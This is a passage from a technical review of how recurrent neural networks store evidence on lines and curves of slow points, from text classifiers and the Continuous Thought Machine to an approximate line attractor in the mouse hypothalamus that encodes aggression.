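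The follow-up paper, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026), adds ATIS, a set of airline queries in which almost 74 percent ask about flights. A GRU with 64 units classified 93.7 percent of the test queries correctly across 16 intents. Its states needed nine dimensions, well below the 15 that a simplex for 16 classes would need. The common intents formed separate clusters, but most of the rare ones merged into one dense region. The network was trained on only six queries about meals and never identified that intent correctly.

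A separate cluster did not guarantee correct classification either. Queries about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct group, but the readout weights for that intent pointed elsewhere, and the network missed three quarters of them. Queries about aircraft overlapped with a neighbouring group, yet the network identified two thirds of them because the readout weights pointed toward them. So a network learns the simplex when it has plenty of balanced examples and enough text to accumulate evidence, but real datasets often lack both.

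### One line for each context

Unlike text classification, where the network must work out which words matter, context-dependent integration includes a cue that indicates which evidence to use. The network receives two noisy streams of numbers and must report the running sum of one while ignoring the other. In a 2013 version by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, the streams carry evidence about motion and colour.

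The context cue stays on throughout the trial, so each context has its own fixed points. Trained networks typically form two lines of slow points, one for each context, in different regions of the state space.

Two units are enough to show how a cue can let one stream in and keep the other out. In context A, both units copy unit 1:

h₁(t+1) = h₁(t) + x₁(t)

h₂(t+1) = h₁(t) + x₂(t)

In context B, both copy unit 2:

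h₁(t+1) = h₂(t) + x₁(t)

h₂(t+1) = h₂(t) + x₂(t)

Any state with two equal numbers stays where it is in both contexts, so each context has a line of fixed points along (1, 1). (The two lines coincide here for simplicity.) An input of 1 from the first stream puts the state at (1, 0). The next update takes it to (1, 1) in context A, where it stays, and to (0, 0) in context B. An input of 1 from the second stream puts the state at (0, 1), which goes to (0, 0) in context A and (1, 1) in context B. The right eigenvector is the same in both contexts, but the left eigenvector, which determines what gets stored, is (1, 0) in context A and (0, 1) in context B.

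In this model the irrelevant stream disappears after one step, but in trained networks it remains visible in the activity. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, could read the average strength of both streams from the activity of ordinary networks in either context. The networks therefore take in the irrelevant stream but do not add it to the total.

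The context cue changes how inputs affect the total throughout a trial, as "not" does for a few words in the sentiment networks, and neither counts as evidence itself.

### What thousands of networks have in common

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested how much depends on the type of network. They used the same four types as in the sentiment study, with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. They trained each of the 96 configurations from 30 random starts, which gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, the sine waves and context-dependent integration.

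All four types formed approximate line attractors on the integration task, with either activation function. On the other two tasks, the networks had much the same fixed points as Sussillo and Barak found. The agreement on the three-bit task is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers left out the less than 10 percent of networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number.

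The patterns of activity varied much more. A standard comparison measures how well a linear transformation can match one network's activity to another's. By this measure, networks clustered by type and activation function. In one comparison, a trained network resembled two untrained networks more closely than it resembled another trained network with a different activation function. Similar activity is therefore a poor guide to whether two networks solve a task the same way.

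Networks also differed in how many slow directions they used. Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearized the networks at points along the line and removed directions one by one, starting with those that decay fastest. In vanilla networks, one direction with an eigenvalue close to 1 did nearly all the integrating. Gated networks had many eigenvalues close to 1 and spread the running total over several directions, probably because gates let single units hold a value.

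If five directions each hold a fifth of the memory, removing the slowest one leaves 80 percent intact. A researcher who expected a single direction to hold all of it might wrongly conclude that the network does not depend on slow directions.

The integration task almost requires a line attractor, because the network must output the running sum itself, and the trials last only 30 steps. It would be more surprising to find the same regularity in tasks where a running sum is only one way to get the answer. If every type of network that solves a task has a certain property, finding that property in a brain circuit suggests that the circuit solves a similar task, but says little about how the circuit is built.

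### Networks pushed away from the usual solution

All of these networks learned by ordinary training, which may favour simple solutions even when others would work. To look for others, Qian and Pehlevan first trained a reference network of 128 units on a task. They then trained a second network on the same task with an added penalty for resembling the first:

loss = task error + 0.05 × S

Here S measures how well a linear transformation of the second network's activity predicts the activity of the first. S is close to 1 when the prediction is nearly perfect and 0 when it fails completely. The same penalty applied to a third network for resembling either of the first two.

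Any two networks that solve a task must agree in the part of their activity that the readout uses, so the researchers removed this part before computing S. They then penalised the new network when its activity predicted the old network's activity. Had they penalised prediction in the other direction, the new network could have copied the old solution and avoided the penalty by adding a lot of irrelevant activity, which would be hard to predict from the old network. Adding irrelevant activity doesn't avoid the penalty they used, because the copied solution would still predict the old network's activity.

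They used three tasks: context-dependent integration, the three-bit memory, and a task in which the network sees an angle, waits, and reports it. For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks on each task, varying the random starts and the strength of the initial weights.

On the integration task, every ordinary network formed the usual two line attractors. The penalised networks instead had unstable fixed points, and their state oscillated rather than settling at them. A linear readout could easily distinguish the contexts in ordinary networks, but the first penalised network required a nonlinear readout for similar accuracy.

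On the three-bit task, the first penalised network had no stable point for any of the eight memories. The second had a fixed point for each memory, but all eight were unstable. Both still produced the right output apart from small visible errors.

In the angle task, ordinary networks store the angle on a ring of slow points during the wait. In the first penalised network, the activity instead rotates during the wait, and the direction that encodes the angle rotates with it.

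A network can hold a value in a state that keeps rotating. Suppose a two-unit network rotates its state by 30 degrees at each step without changing its length. An input of size c puts the state at (c, 0). One step later it is at (0.87c, 0.5c), and after three steps it is at (0, c). The only fixed point is the origin, so a search for slow points would find no line, but undoing the rotation still recovers c.

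How well did the penalised networks perform? Under the conditions they had trained on, they usually did somewhat worse than ordinary networks. Under harder conditions the results were mixed:

| Task | Performance under harder conditions |
|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | The second penalised network did moderately better than ordinary networks when noise was high, and coped with longer trials |
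| Three-bit memory | Most networks were nearly equal; the second penalised network did better when noise was high |
| Remembering an angle | The first penalised network did clearly better with high noise and a long wait, but clearly worse with a short wait; the second never did better |

These results come from two penalised networks per task, so they show that such solutions exist but not how common they are. None of the tasks involves text. The vanilla network with an unstable oscillation in the sentiment study suggests that text classification also has alternative solutions, although that network was less accurate than the gated ones.

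A network can therefore perform well on a memory task without storing its memory on a line, so confirming a line requires examining the dynamics, in artificial networks and brains alike. For an artificial network with ordinary training, a line is still a good first guess, because Qian and Pehlevan found one in all 40 ordinary networks on the integration task. The guess is much less safe for a brain, because brains probably learn in a very different way. Qian and Pehlevan cite a 2025 study by Pagan and colleagues in which a large population of trained networks covered only one corner of the range of solutions that fitted recordings from animals.

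### State-space models and the Continuous Thought Machine

Al Mubasher and Awad include structured state-space models among the newer types of model that also carry a state from step to step. These models process long sequences by compressing the past into that state. In the simplest of them, each layer updates its state linearly, so the Jacobian of the update is the same everywhere and the time constants can be computed directly from the weights. These constants measure how long one layer can hold a value, but not how the whole stack of layers uses it.

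The Continuous Thought Machine, which Darlow and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs a proper search for line attractors. It runs for a fixed number of internal steps, called ticks, on a single input such as a photograph. At each tick it attends to part of the image and updates the activity of its neurons. For many pairs of neurons, it keeps a running average of the product of their activities, and it reads its answer from these averages rather than directly from the neurons. The averages form a separate memory, which also determines where the model attends next.

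Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, analysed a version with 4,096 neurons that classifies photographs in 50 ticks. At a given tick, he froze the memory, the image features and the neurons' recent history, then applied the update repeatedly. The activity settled at a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. He also restarted the process 3,456 times from random states and from states that belonged to other images, and each time it reached the same point as before.

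These points attract the state very strongly. The largest eigenvalue typically has magnitude 0.15, which corresponds to a time constant of about half a tick. Even the highest value found, 0.95, gives only about 20 ticks. The neurons therefore have no line of slow points on which to hold a total.

The state still never comes to rest, because the memory changes at every tick and the fixed point moves with it. Each update takes the state most of the way to the current fixed point, but the point then moves, so the state follows one tick behind. On average, the state is 5.9 from the previous tick's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one.

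The eigenvalues don't show that a small disturbance can grow before it fades, typically by a factor of up to 3.2 in a single tick. This growth happens when activity in one direction feeds strongly into another. For example, a matrix with rows (0.1, 3) and (0, 0.1) has no eigenvalue above 0.1, but it turns (0, 1) into (3, 0.1) in one tick before the activity dies away.

The strong attraction comes mainly from the architecture, though training strengthened it. When Hannagan gave the same image features to a version with an untrained recurrent part, the typical largest eigenvalue was already 0.24. Two smaller models, trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, had values of about 0.1 or less.

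The accumulation happens in the separate memory. Its averages are designed to decay at learned rates, but in this model they decay negligibly over 50 ticks, so every tick counts about equally. The order of the neural states hardly affects the answer. When Hannagan fed the same states into the memory in random order, the final accuracy stayed at 72 percent. But the answer does depend on a whole series of states. When he froze the neurons after the fourth tick and let the memory go on averaging, accuracy fell from 73 to 28 percent.

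Whether this model contains an integrator therefore depends on what counts as its state. Hannagan looked for fixed points of the neurons with the memory frozen, and under that condition nothing accumulates. But the running averages affect what the model does next, so they are part of the state by Al Mubasher and Awad's definition. The designers of the Continuous Thought Machine built these averages in, so it doesn't have to learn slow directions to keep a total, as a sentiment network does. The analysis covers only image classification, where the input never changes, and the neurons might behave differently in a task with a stream of new evidence.

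## How long the stored value lasts and whether the line is a true attractor

A sentiment network has no built-in running averages, unlike the Continuous Thought Machine, so its stored total lasts only as long as the trained weights maintain it. An exact line of fixed points would maintain the total forever, but training produces lines of slow points, along which the total drifts. Whether it persists depends on how fast it drifts and how long one waits.

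### Why training produces slow points

An exact line requires exact weights. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, studied what replaces the line when the weights are slightly off. In one of their examples, two units inhibit each other. With a small extra weight a from each unit to itself, the equations are

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 + a x₁ − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 + a x₂ − x₁)

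When a is 0, every state in which x₁ and x₂ are non-negative and add up to 1 is a fixed point. The network can therefore store any difference d = x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1. When a is slightly above or below 0, the state still moves quickly to where x₁ and x₂ add up to about 1, but d then changes at the rate a × d. Starting from d = 0.5, the stored value changes like this:

| Time | a = −0.01 | a = 0 | a = 0.01 |
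|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

With a = −0.01, the network has a single stable fixed point in the middle of the old line. With a = 0.01, it has a stable fixed point at each end and a saddle in the middle. The three networks behave similarly for the first 10 time units but very differently after 500.

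Ságodi and colleagues calculate that a small random change to all the weights of this network leaves a single stable point three times out of four, and two stable points with a saddle otherwise. The chance that it leaves an exact line is zero. Training also changes weights in small, partly random steps, so it has practically no chance of stopping at an exact line.

Training also does little to bring a network very close to a true line attractor, because once the drift over a training example is too small to affect the error, further training does almost nothing to reduce the drift. Sussillo and Barak point out that few realistic tasks need infinite memory, and that noise can make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed point.

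If the examples are short, a network can succeed without a lasting state. *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks* (2026) describes networks trained to produce activity at a target location. With short evaluation windows, the readout was highly accurate, but the activity was a brief spike that decayed once the input stopped. The paper calls this the default outcome of training, so good performance within the training window is poor evidence of memory beyond it.

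### A plane of slow points with two fixed points

Sussillo and Barak's moving-average network shows that a trained network can look different over short and long times. It has 100 units and receives one-second pulses with random values between −1 and 1, at intervals of 5 to 30 seconds. A second input signals when a pulse is present. Just before each new pulse, the network must output the average of the last two pulse values.

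The network has to store the last two pulses, not just their average, and replace the older one when a new pulse arrives. If the pulses are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.8, the correct outputs after the second and third pulses are 0.2 and 0.3. To produce 0.3, the network needs the −0.2, which it can't recover from the previous average of 0.2 alone.

A designer might build a plane of fixed points for this, with one dimension for each number. The trained network instead has a curved sheet of slow points. At each of them, two eigenvalues are close to zero and the other 98 directions decay quickly. (The network runs in continuous time, so zero is the value for perfect memory.)

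The search found only two fixed points on the whole sheet. One is stable in both directions along the sheet, and the second is stable in one direction and unstable in the other. These may be ghosts rather than true fixed points, since q there is about 10⁻²¹ and not exactly zero, but the speed is too low for the distinction to matter in practice.

To see the drift, Sussillo and Barak started the network at slow points with q no higher than 10⁻⁷ and ran it without input for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for a normal trial. The states moved slowly along the sheet in a pattern organised by the two fixed points. At q = 10⁻⁷ the state moves about 0.00045 units per second, so at constant speed it would cover 0.013 units in 30 seconds and 0.45 in 1,000.

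The map of the sheet also includes points with q as high as 10⁻⁴. At that value, the state would move 0.42 in 30 seconds, which is hard to call negligible. So the map covers more than the part of the sheet that can hold a value accurately through a trial.

They also replaced the network with a patchwork of linear systems around 2,000 slow points, always using the system at the nearest point. This patchwork was much better at storing a new value than at moving the previous one from one dimension to the other. Twenty seconds after a pulse, its typical error was about 0.08 for the new value and about 0.27 for the previous one.

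### Adding noise to the weights

Sussillo and Barak then added random noise to the network's recurrent weights, with standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1. They made 50 noisy networks at each level and tested each one on 1,000 examples. At a standard deviation of 0.006, the networks were far less accurate but could still do the task. Their mean squared error averaged less than 0.01, compared with about 10⁻⁷ without noise, so the typical error rose from about 0.0003 to at most 0.1.

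The main fault was that the output drifted. The sheet of slow points was still in roughly the same place, but the state moved faster at every point on it, and a new fixed point had appeared away from the sheet.

Independent changes to the weights partly cancel, which may explain why the network could tolerate this much noise. In a rough calculation, noise of 0.006 shifts a slow eigenvalue by only about 0.006 per second, provided that the left and right eigenvectors coincide and the units are not saturated. This gives a time constant of about 170 seconds. Over 30 seconds, a stored value would shrink by about 16 percent or grow by about 20 percent, depending on the sign of the shift. If the left and right eigenvectors differ a lot, the shift can be much larger.

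Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to explain why the sheet survived. The theorem applies to a bounded curve or surface of fixed points if nearby states return to it quickly. A small enough change to the dynamics then leaves a curve or surface of the same shape close to the original, called a slow manifold. Nearby states still flow to it, and any motion along it is slow. The theorem doesn't establish how small the change must be for a given network, so it still takes a simulation to find out whether 0.006 is small enough.

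### How large the error can become

The same work gives a simple limit on the error. If v is the highest speed anywhere on the slow manifold, then

average error after time t ≤ v × t

because no state can travel further than its top speed allows. In the two-unit example with a = −0.01, d changes by at most 0.01 per unit of time. After 10 units, the limit is 0.1 and the largest actual error is 0.095. After 500 units, the limit is 5, which is useless because no stored value can be wrong by more than 1.

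Over long periods, the error depends on where the drift leads. Suppose a network stores an angle on a ring with eight evenly spaced stable points and a saddle halfway between each neighboring pair. Every angle eventually drifts to the nearest stable point, so the final error is at most 22.5 degrees. If the ring has no fixed points, the state keeps circling and the error can reach 180 degrees.

Ságodi and colleagues tested these predictions on vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs. Some networks had to track a direction while turning, in trials of 256 steps, and others had to remember a direction through a delay. Most of the networks had a slow ring, usually with alternating stable points and saddles. In the tracking task, the errors at 256 steps were within the limit. Some networks that were equally accurate at that step differed greatly in the long run because they had different numbers of fixed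 points.

Slower drift is not always better. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, ran networks on the tracking task for up to 2,048 steps, far longer than in training. GRUs and LSTMs had broken the ring into separate stable points. A network in which inhibitory units divide the activity of the others had a much flatter ring and slower drift, but its error kept growing because nothing on a flat ring corrects errors caused by noise. In the GRUs and LSTMs, the stable points introduced a small rounding error but kept the total error within bounds.

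The line in a gated sentiment network could also contain a few isolated stable points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted points as approximately fixed if a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per token. If that speed stayed constant, the unit would change by less than 0.02 over an average Yelp review but could change by close to 1 over 10,000 tokens. The threshold is strict enough for reviews, but it doesn't show where the state would eventually settle.

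*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports that networks trained to delay a response developed either slow points or limit cycles, which are loops that the state keeps travelling round. Which one developed depended on the learning rate and on details of the task, such as whether the trial continued after the response. In networks with limit cycles, as in Qian and Pehlevan's rotating networks, the speed of the state is a poor measure of forgetting.

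### A line that leads to a stable fixed point

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the line-attractor account of a well-known decision network, the 100-unit network from the 2013 study of motion and colour. Valerio Mante, who led that study, is also a co-author of the 2025 paper.

Marraffa and colleagues' method starts from a fixed point. Near a stable fixed point, activity in most directions decays quickly, while activity in the slowest direction lingers. A straight line along that slowest direction describes the network accurately only close to the fixed point. Further out, the network's nonlinearity bends the line into a curve, which they call a spectral submanifold. A state that starts on this curve stays on it.

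An algorithm fits the curve to simulated runs of the network. It then fits one equation for the speed along the curve:

dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + a₄η⁴ + a₅η⁵

Here η is the position along the curve, measured from the fixed point. Fixed points are the values of η where the right-hand side is zero, and the sign of the right-hand side between them gives the direction of drift. In the leaky two-unit integrator, the curve is the straight line along (2, 1).

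Before the evidence arrives, the decision network has a stable fixed point near its starting state. The state moves quickly to a slow curve that passes through this point, then moves slowly along the curve towards the point. On this account, the "line attractor" of 2013 is the slow curve. The network also has two other stable points, one for each choice, but the state doesn't go near them during this period.

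When the evidence is strong enough, the stable fixed point near the start disappears, and an unstable one separates the two choices. The evidence also determines where the unstable point lies, and so which choice the state moves towards. The whole change happens as the strength of the relevant evidence goes from about −0.015 to 0.020, a small part of the task's range of −0.15 to 0.15.

Marraffa and colleagues object to the usual slow-point analysis because the threshold for slowness is subjective and because the theorems that justify linear approximations apply near fixed points, not slow points. Both objections are fair, although Sussillo and Barak's equation for slow points allows for drift and doesn't rely on such a theorem.

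The new account fits this network well, but it may not fit networks trained on other tasks. This network learned to keep its output constant before the evidence and then move it to +1 or −1, so a resting point and two choice points are a natural solution. A network that has to report a running sum might have a much flatter curve, or more fixed points along it.

The same method showed that the "ring attractor" in a 256-unit network that remembers an angle is a loop with one stable and one unstable fixed point, joined by two slow paths. The network can report the angle after an ordinary delay, but after a long enough delay, almost every angle drifts to the same one.

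### What the two descriptions predict

An exact line and a slow curve predict almost the same thing when the delay is much shorter than the curve's time constant. With a time constant of 10 seconds, the slow curve still holds 90 percent of the stored value after 1 second, and noisy recordings might not reveal the loss. After 30 seconds, the curve holds 5 percent, while an exact line still holds the full value.

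| Condition | Exact line of fixed points | Slow curve leading to one stable point |
|---|---|---|
| Short delay | Value stays the same | Value stays almost the same |
| Long delay | Value stays the same | All values end up close together |
| Noise along the line | Errors keep accumulating | Errors accumulate, then level off |
| Weak, steady input | Value keeps growing until the line ends | Value settles where the input and the decay balance |

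When recordings are short, the direction of the drift is the best clue to whether the line is exact or only a slow curve. High and low values both drift towards the same point on a slow curve, while noise on an exact line is as likely to push a value away from the middle as towards it.

When a slow curve leads to one stable point, only the point is strictly an attractor. Ságodi and colleagues still call such a curve an approximate continuous attractor if states reach it quickly and drift slowly along it. The name is reasonable for a memory that has to last seconds, or the length of a review, but it could mislead someone who wants to know what the network will do after an hour.

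### Time horizon, tolerated error and input

A claim that a network holds a value, or that its state persists, is incomplete unless it specifies how long the value or state must last, how much error is acceptable, and what input the network receives in the meantime.

If a discrete-time network stores a total along a direction with λ = 0.995, the time constant is about 200 steps. With zero input, a fraction 0.995^k of the total remains after k steps. The error stays within 10 percent for 21 steps and within 50 percent for 138. After 175 steps, the average length of a Yelp review in words, 42 percent of the total remains.

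In general, the longest time for which the error stays within a fraction e is

T = τ × ln(1/(1 − e))

T is about a tenth of the time constant for an error of 10 percent. Keeping 90 percent of a total for 175 steps, the length of an average review, therefore requires a time constant of about 1,660 steps. The slowest direction in the Yelp LSTM has a time constant of roughly 1,000 steps, so it loses between 10 and 20 percent of the total over an average review.

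A classifier may need only the sign of the total. With λ = 0.995, zero input and a fixed point at 0, a total of −1 shrinks towards 0 but never becomes positive, so in a noiseless network the answer would stay "negative" indefinitely. If the fixed point is at +0.2 instead, the total turns positive after 358 steps.

Even a very weak input can move the fixed point. Suppose each supposedly neutral word adds 0.005 to the total. The fixed point is then at +1, because a total of 1 loses 0.005 at each step and gains it back. A stored total of −1 now changes as follows:

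| Steps | Zero input | 0.005 added at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 21 | −0.90 | −0.80 |
| 138 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 175 | −0.42 | +0.17 |
| 1,000 | −0.01 | +0.99 |

The eigenvalue is 0.995 in both columns. The network still gives the right answer after 1,000 steps of zero input, but when neutral words are slightly positive, it gives the wrong one before the end of an average review.

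## The persistence criterion in animals and the line attractor found in mice

In *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, Anderson and Adolphs (2014) use biologists' persistence criterion for emotion states to distinguish emotional behaviours from reflexes. They write that emotional behaviours, "or associated state variables, often outlast the stimuli that elicit them". When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks once and stops, but heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormones can stay high for many minutes after a threat. The criterion doesn't specify how long a state must last, how much it may fade, or what input the animal may receive in the meantime.

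The word "often" makes persistence a typical feature of emotion rather than a requirement. The phrase "or associated state variables" means the behaviour can stop as long as an internal state continues. Anyone who applies the criterion therefore has to choose what to measure, and that choice can change whether the criterion is met.

*Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* (2025) reports that fruit flies stayed in an aggressive state for minutes after researchers used light to stimulate a group of neurons called aIPg. The activity of these neurons, however, did not outlast the stimulation. Recording only from them would have missed the persistent state, which presumably depends on other cells that receive their signals. The review *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (2026) similarly describes the fly's aggression neurons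 as recruiting other neurons and mainly changing how likely a stimulus is to provoke an attack.

### Five emotion primitives

For Anderson and Adolphs, an emotion is an internal state of the brain that causes behaviour. They separate this state from conscious feeling, which an animal may or may not have. They also don't ask whether a fly has fear or anger in the human sense. Instead, they look for emotion primitives, general properties that emotion states share across species:

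| Emotion primitive | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The state, or the behaviour it drives, outlasts the stimulus | Flies run about more for some time after repeated puffs of air |
| Scalability | The state comes in degrees, and a change of degree can change the behaviour | Prey freezes when a predator is some way off and flees when it comes close |
| Valence | The state is positive or negative, and opposite states tend to produce opposite behaviours | An animal approaches one thing and withdraws from another |
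| Generalisation | A state that one stimulus sets off affects responses to other stimuli, and many stimuli can set off the same state | After a vigorous shaking, honeybees respond more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell |
| Pleiotropy | One state has many effects at once | A fearful animal freezes or flees while its heart rate and stress hormones rise |

Valence here is a property of the animal's state, whereas the valence that a sentiment network adds up is a property of words.

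Anderson and Adolphs suggest starting with behaviours that have some or all of these properties, then testing whether an internal state causes those behaviours. No single property defines an emotion state.

They also suggest that persistence and scalability may have a common source. During an encounter with a predator or rival, an animal's brain may add up sensory signals over time, and the total could set how aroused the animal is. Many neural integrators need persistent activity to hold their total, and this activity may continue after the signals stop. Persistence could then be a by-product of how the brain represents intensity. A line attractor would provide both properties, with position along the line representing intensity.

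### Fitting a model to neurons that drive attack

Nine years later, a team that included Anderson reported such a line in mice (Nair, Karigo et al., 2023, *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*). They studied neurons that carry the oestrogen receptor Esr1 in the VMHvl, a small part of the hypothalamus. Stimulating these neurons makes a male mouse attack, and silencing them stops natural attacks. But very few of them are active specifically during an attack, so the researchers looked for a pattern across the whole population.

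They reanalysed recordings from earlier experiments in which a male mouse met an unfamiliar male in its home cage. A miniature microscope on the mouse's head measured calcium signals, which rise when neurons fire. To estimate an update rule from the recordings, the researchers used a recurrent switching linear dynamical system, whose update is

x(t) = A_z x(t−1) + V_z u(t) + b_z

Here x is a list of hidden variables that summarises the activity of all the recorded neurons; seven or eight were enough. The input u contains the distance between the two mice and the angle at which the resident faced the intruder, as rough stand-ins for what the resident could smell and see. The label z marks which of three or four regimes the system is in, and each regime has its own matrix A, input weights V and constant b. The value of x affects when the system switches regime. A second equation converts x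 back into the activity of the individual neurons.

Within one regime, A serves the same purpose as the Jacobian. The whole model is a patchwork of linear systems, like the one Sussillo and Barak built for their moving-average network. They computed their linear systems from a network whose equations they knew, but Nair and colleagues fitted theirs to data, so an error in the fit can be mistaken for a property of the brain.

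The researchers converted the eigenvalues of A into time constants using a formula they cite from the 2019 study of sentiment networks by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. In the regime where attacks were most common, one direction had a far longer time constant than the rest. That time constant was more than 50 seconds according to the abstract and more than 100 seconds according to the results section.

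That difference corresponds to a tiny change in the eigenvalue. Some of the recordings had 15 frames per second, so 50 seconds is 750 frames and 100 seconds is 1,500, which give eigenvalues of 0.9987 and 0.9993. The recordings of encounters between males also lasted only about five minutes on average, or three time constants of 100 seconds. The length of the memory is therefore hard to estimate precisely, although models without the distance and angle inputs gave similar time constants.

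### The line attractor score

To compare animals and brain regions, Nair and colleagues devised a line attractor score:

score = log₂(τ₁ / τ₂)

where τ₁ is the longest time constant and τ₂ the second longest. If they are 120 and 30 seconds, the ratio is 4 and the score is 2. If they are equal, the score is 0.

In the results section, a score above 0 counts as a sign of a line attractor. This threshold is too low, because τ₁ is by definition the longest time constant, so the score is above 0 whenever τ₁ differs at all from the second longest. The methods section gives a more sensible threshold of 1, which requires τ₁ to be at least twice the second longest time constant.

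A high score doesn't guarantee a long memory either. Time constants of 0.4 and 0.1 seconds also give a score of 2, but a system with those values would lose almost all its stored information within two seconds. A network with two equally slow directions, like the ones that sort news articles into three topics, would score 0 despite its good memory. The score measures whether one direction decays much more slowly than the others, so it needs to be reported with the longest time constant. Nair and colleagues plotted the two together for the VMHvl and a neighbouring region, and the regions separated clearly.

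### What the activity outlasted

In six mice, the neural state in which attacks were common lasted 79.5 seconds on average, while a single bout of attack lasted 4.9 seconds. The state thus continued through many bouts and the pauses between them. However, the persistence criterion requires a state that outlasts a stimulus, and this comparison shows only that the state outlasts a behaviour, because the intruder was usually still in the cage.

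Activity along the slow direction also rose as the encounter escalated, which fits scalability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the activity averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting (a milder form of aggression), and 0.82 during attack.

The pauses provide better evidence that the activity reflects more than movement. A pause between bouts of sniffing looks the same to a human observer as a pause between bouts of attack, but a simple threshold on activity along the slow direction distinguished them with an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.83.

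The closest match to the persistence criterion came after the researchers removed the intruder, when activity stayed high, falling over tens of seconds. With a time constant of 100 seconds, 74 percent of the activity would remain after 30 seconds and 55 percent after a minute. With a time constant of 50 seconds, 55 percent would remain after 30 seconds and 30 percent after a minute.

However, a mouse's smell remains in the cage after the mouse is taken out, and earlier work had found that VMHvl neurons respond to male urine. Some of the lasting activity could therefore be a response to the smell.

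In some experiments, a second male arrived 30 to 60 seconds after the first had left. Activity jumped away from the line and then returned to nearly the same point on it. In the terms used for sentiment networks, the second male's arrival was a strong input with a small projection onto the slow direction, so its large immediate effect mostly faded. A line attractor would be expected to respond this way, though the second male's later behaviour was also an input and could have affected where the activity settled.

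### Time constants and aggressive mice

Mice with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking. Across 14 mice, r² was 0.77, so a straight-line relationship accounts for 77 percent of the variation in time spent attacking. Nair and colleagues suggest that individual differences in aggressiveness may reflect the dynamics of these neurons.

The direction of the relationship could also be reversed. A mouse that fights for most of a recording keeps supplying its neurons with fight-related input. The model includes only crude measures of input, so it may attribute some of the resulting activity to slow internal dynamics. Extreme animals can also have a large influence on a correlation in a group of 14, and in this sample three mice never attacked and five attacked without sniffing or mounting first.

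The method does not produce a line from every set of recordings. When Nair and colleagues applied it to neurons in the medial preoptic area, which can trigger mating behaviour, the line attractor scores were close to 0. Activity there rotated through a sequence as the male moved from sniffing to mounting to intromission. During fights, the activity switched on and off with each attack.

In the VMHvl, by contrast, they found a slow line during mating as well as fighting. The neurons contributing to the two lines overlapped by only about 8 percent. A line attractor in this region is therefore not specific to aggression, and its meaning depends on which neurons contribute to it.

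### Why a fitted model was not enough

Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, explain that a line attractor, a system with two stable states, and an input-driven system with one point attractor can all produce indistinguishable recordings. Activity that climbs through a fight might mean that a circuit is adding up its input, or that its activity fades quickly but it receives a growing input from elsewhere.

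Disturbing a system can show whether it has a point attractor, a line attractor, or two stable states. Tolle and colleagues simulated all three, interrupted the simulations at random moments by setting hidden variables to new values, and fitted models to the results. A flexible nonlinear model recovered the right dynamics each time. A single linear model recovered the point and line attractors but merged the two stable states into one. So an analyst needs both suitable disturbances and a model that can represent the true mechanism.

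Even without disturbing the neurons, a better model of the same data can show how confident to be in the fit. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* applied such a model to one of the mice from the 2023 study, using 104 neurons and about 343 seconds of recording. The model again had dynamics like a line attractor's, with only two hidden variables. This makes it less likely that the line came from a quirk of the original model, at least in that mouse, but it can't rule out a slow input from another region. Nair and colleagues had said that a definitive test would require disturbing the neurons directly.

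### Adding pulses of light

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) carried out that test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Their microscope could activate chosen neurons one by one, but it required the mouse's head to stay fixed, which prevented fighting. So they had the mouse watch other mice fight, which some VMHvl neurons also respond to. In freely moving animals, about 70 percent of the neurons that contributed to the slow direction were the same for watching and fighting.

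The researchers let each head-fixed mouse watch fights through a perforated screen and fitted a model with one slow and one fast direction. Then they removed the other mice and activated the five neurons that contributed most to one of the directions and responded reliably to light. Each pulse lasted 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

A leaky integrator should respond to such pulses in a predictable way. Suppose each pulse adds 1 unit and activity decays for 20 seconds before the next. The peaks would then be:

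| Time constant | Pulse 1 | Pulse 2 | Pulse 3 | Pulse 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 50 seconds | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.12 | 2.42 |
| 100 seconds | 1.00 | 1.82 | 2.49 | 3.04 |

When the researchers activated neurons from the slow direction in eight mice, activity decayed slowly after each pulse but did not return to its starting level, so the next pulse raised it further. When they activated neurons from the fast direction in seven mice, activity returned to its starting level before the next pulse. Activating random neurons that contributed to neither direction did not move the state along either one.

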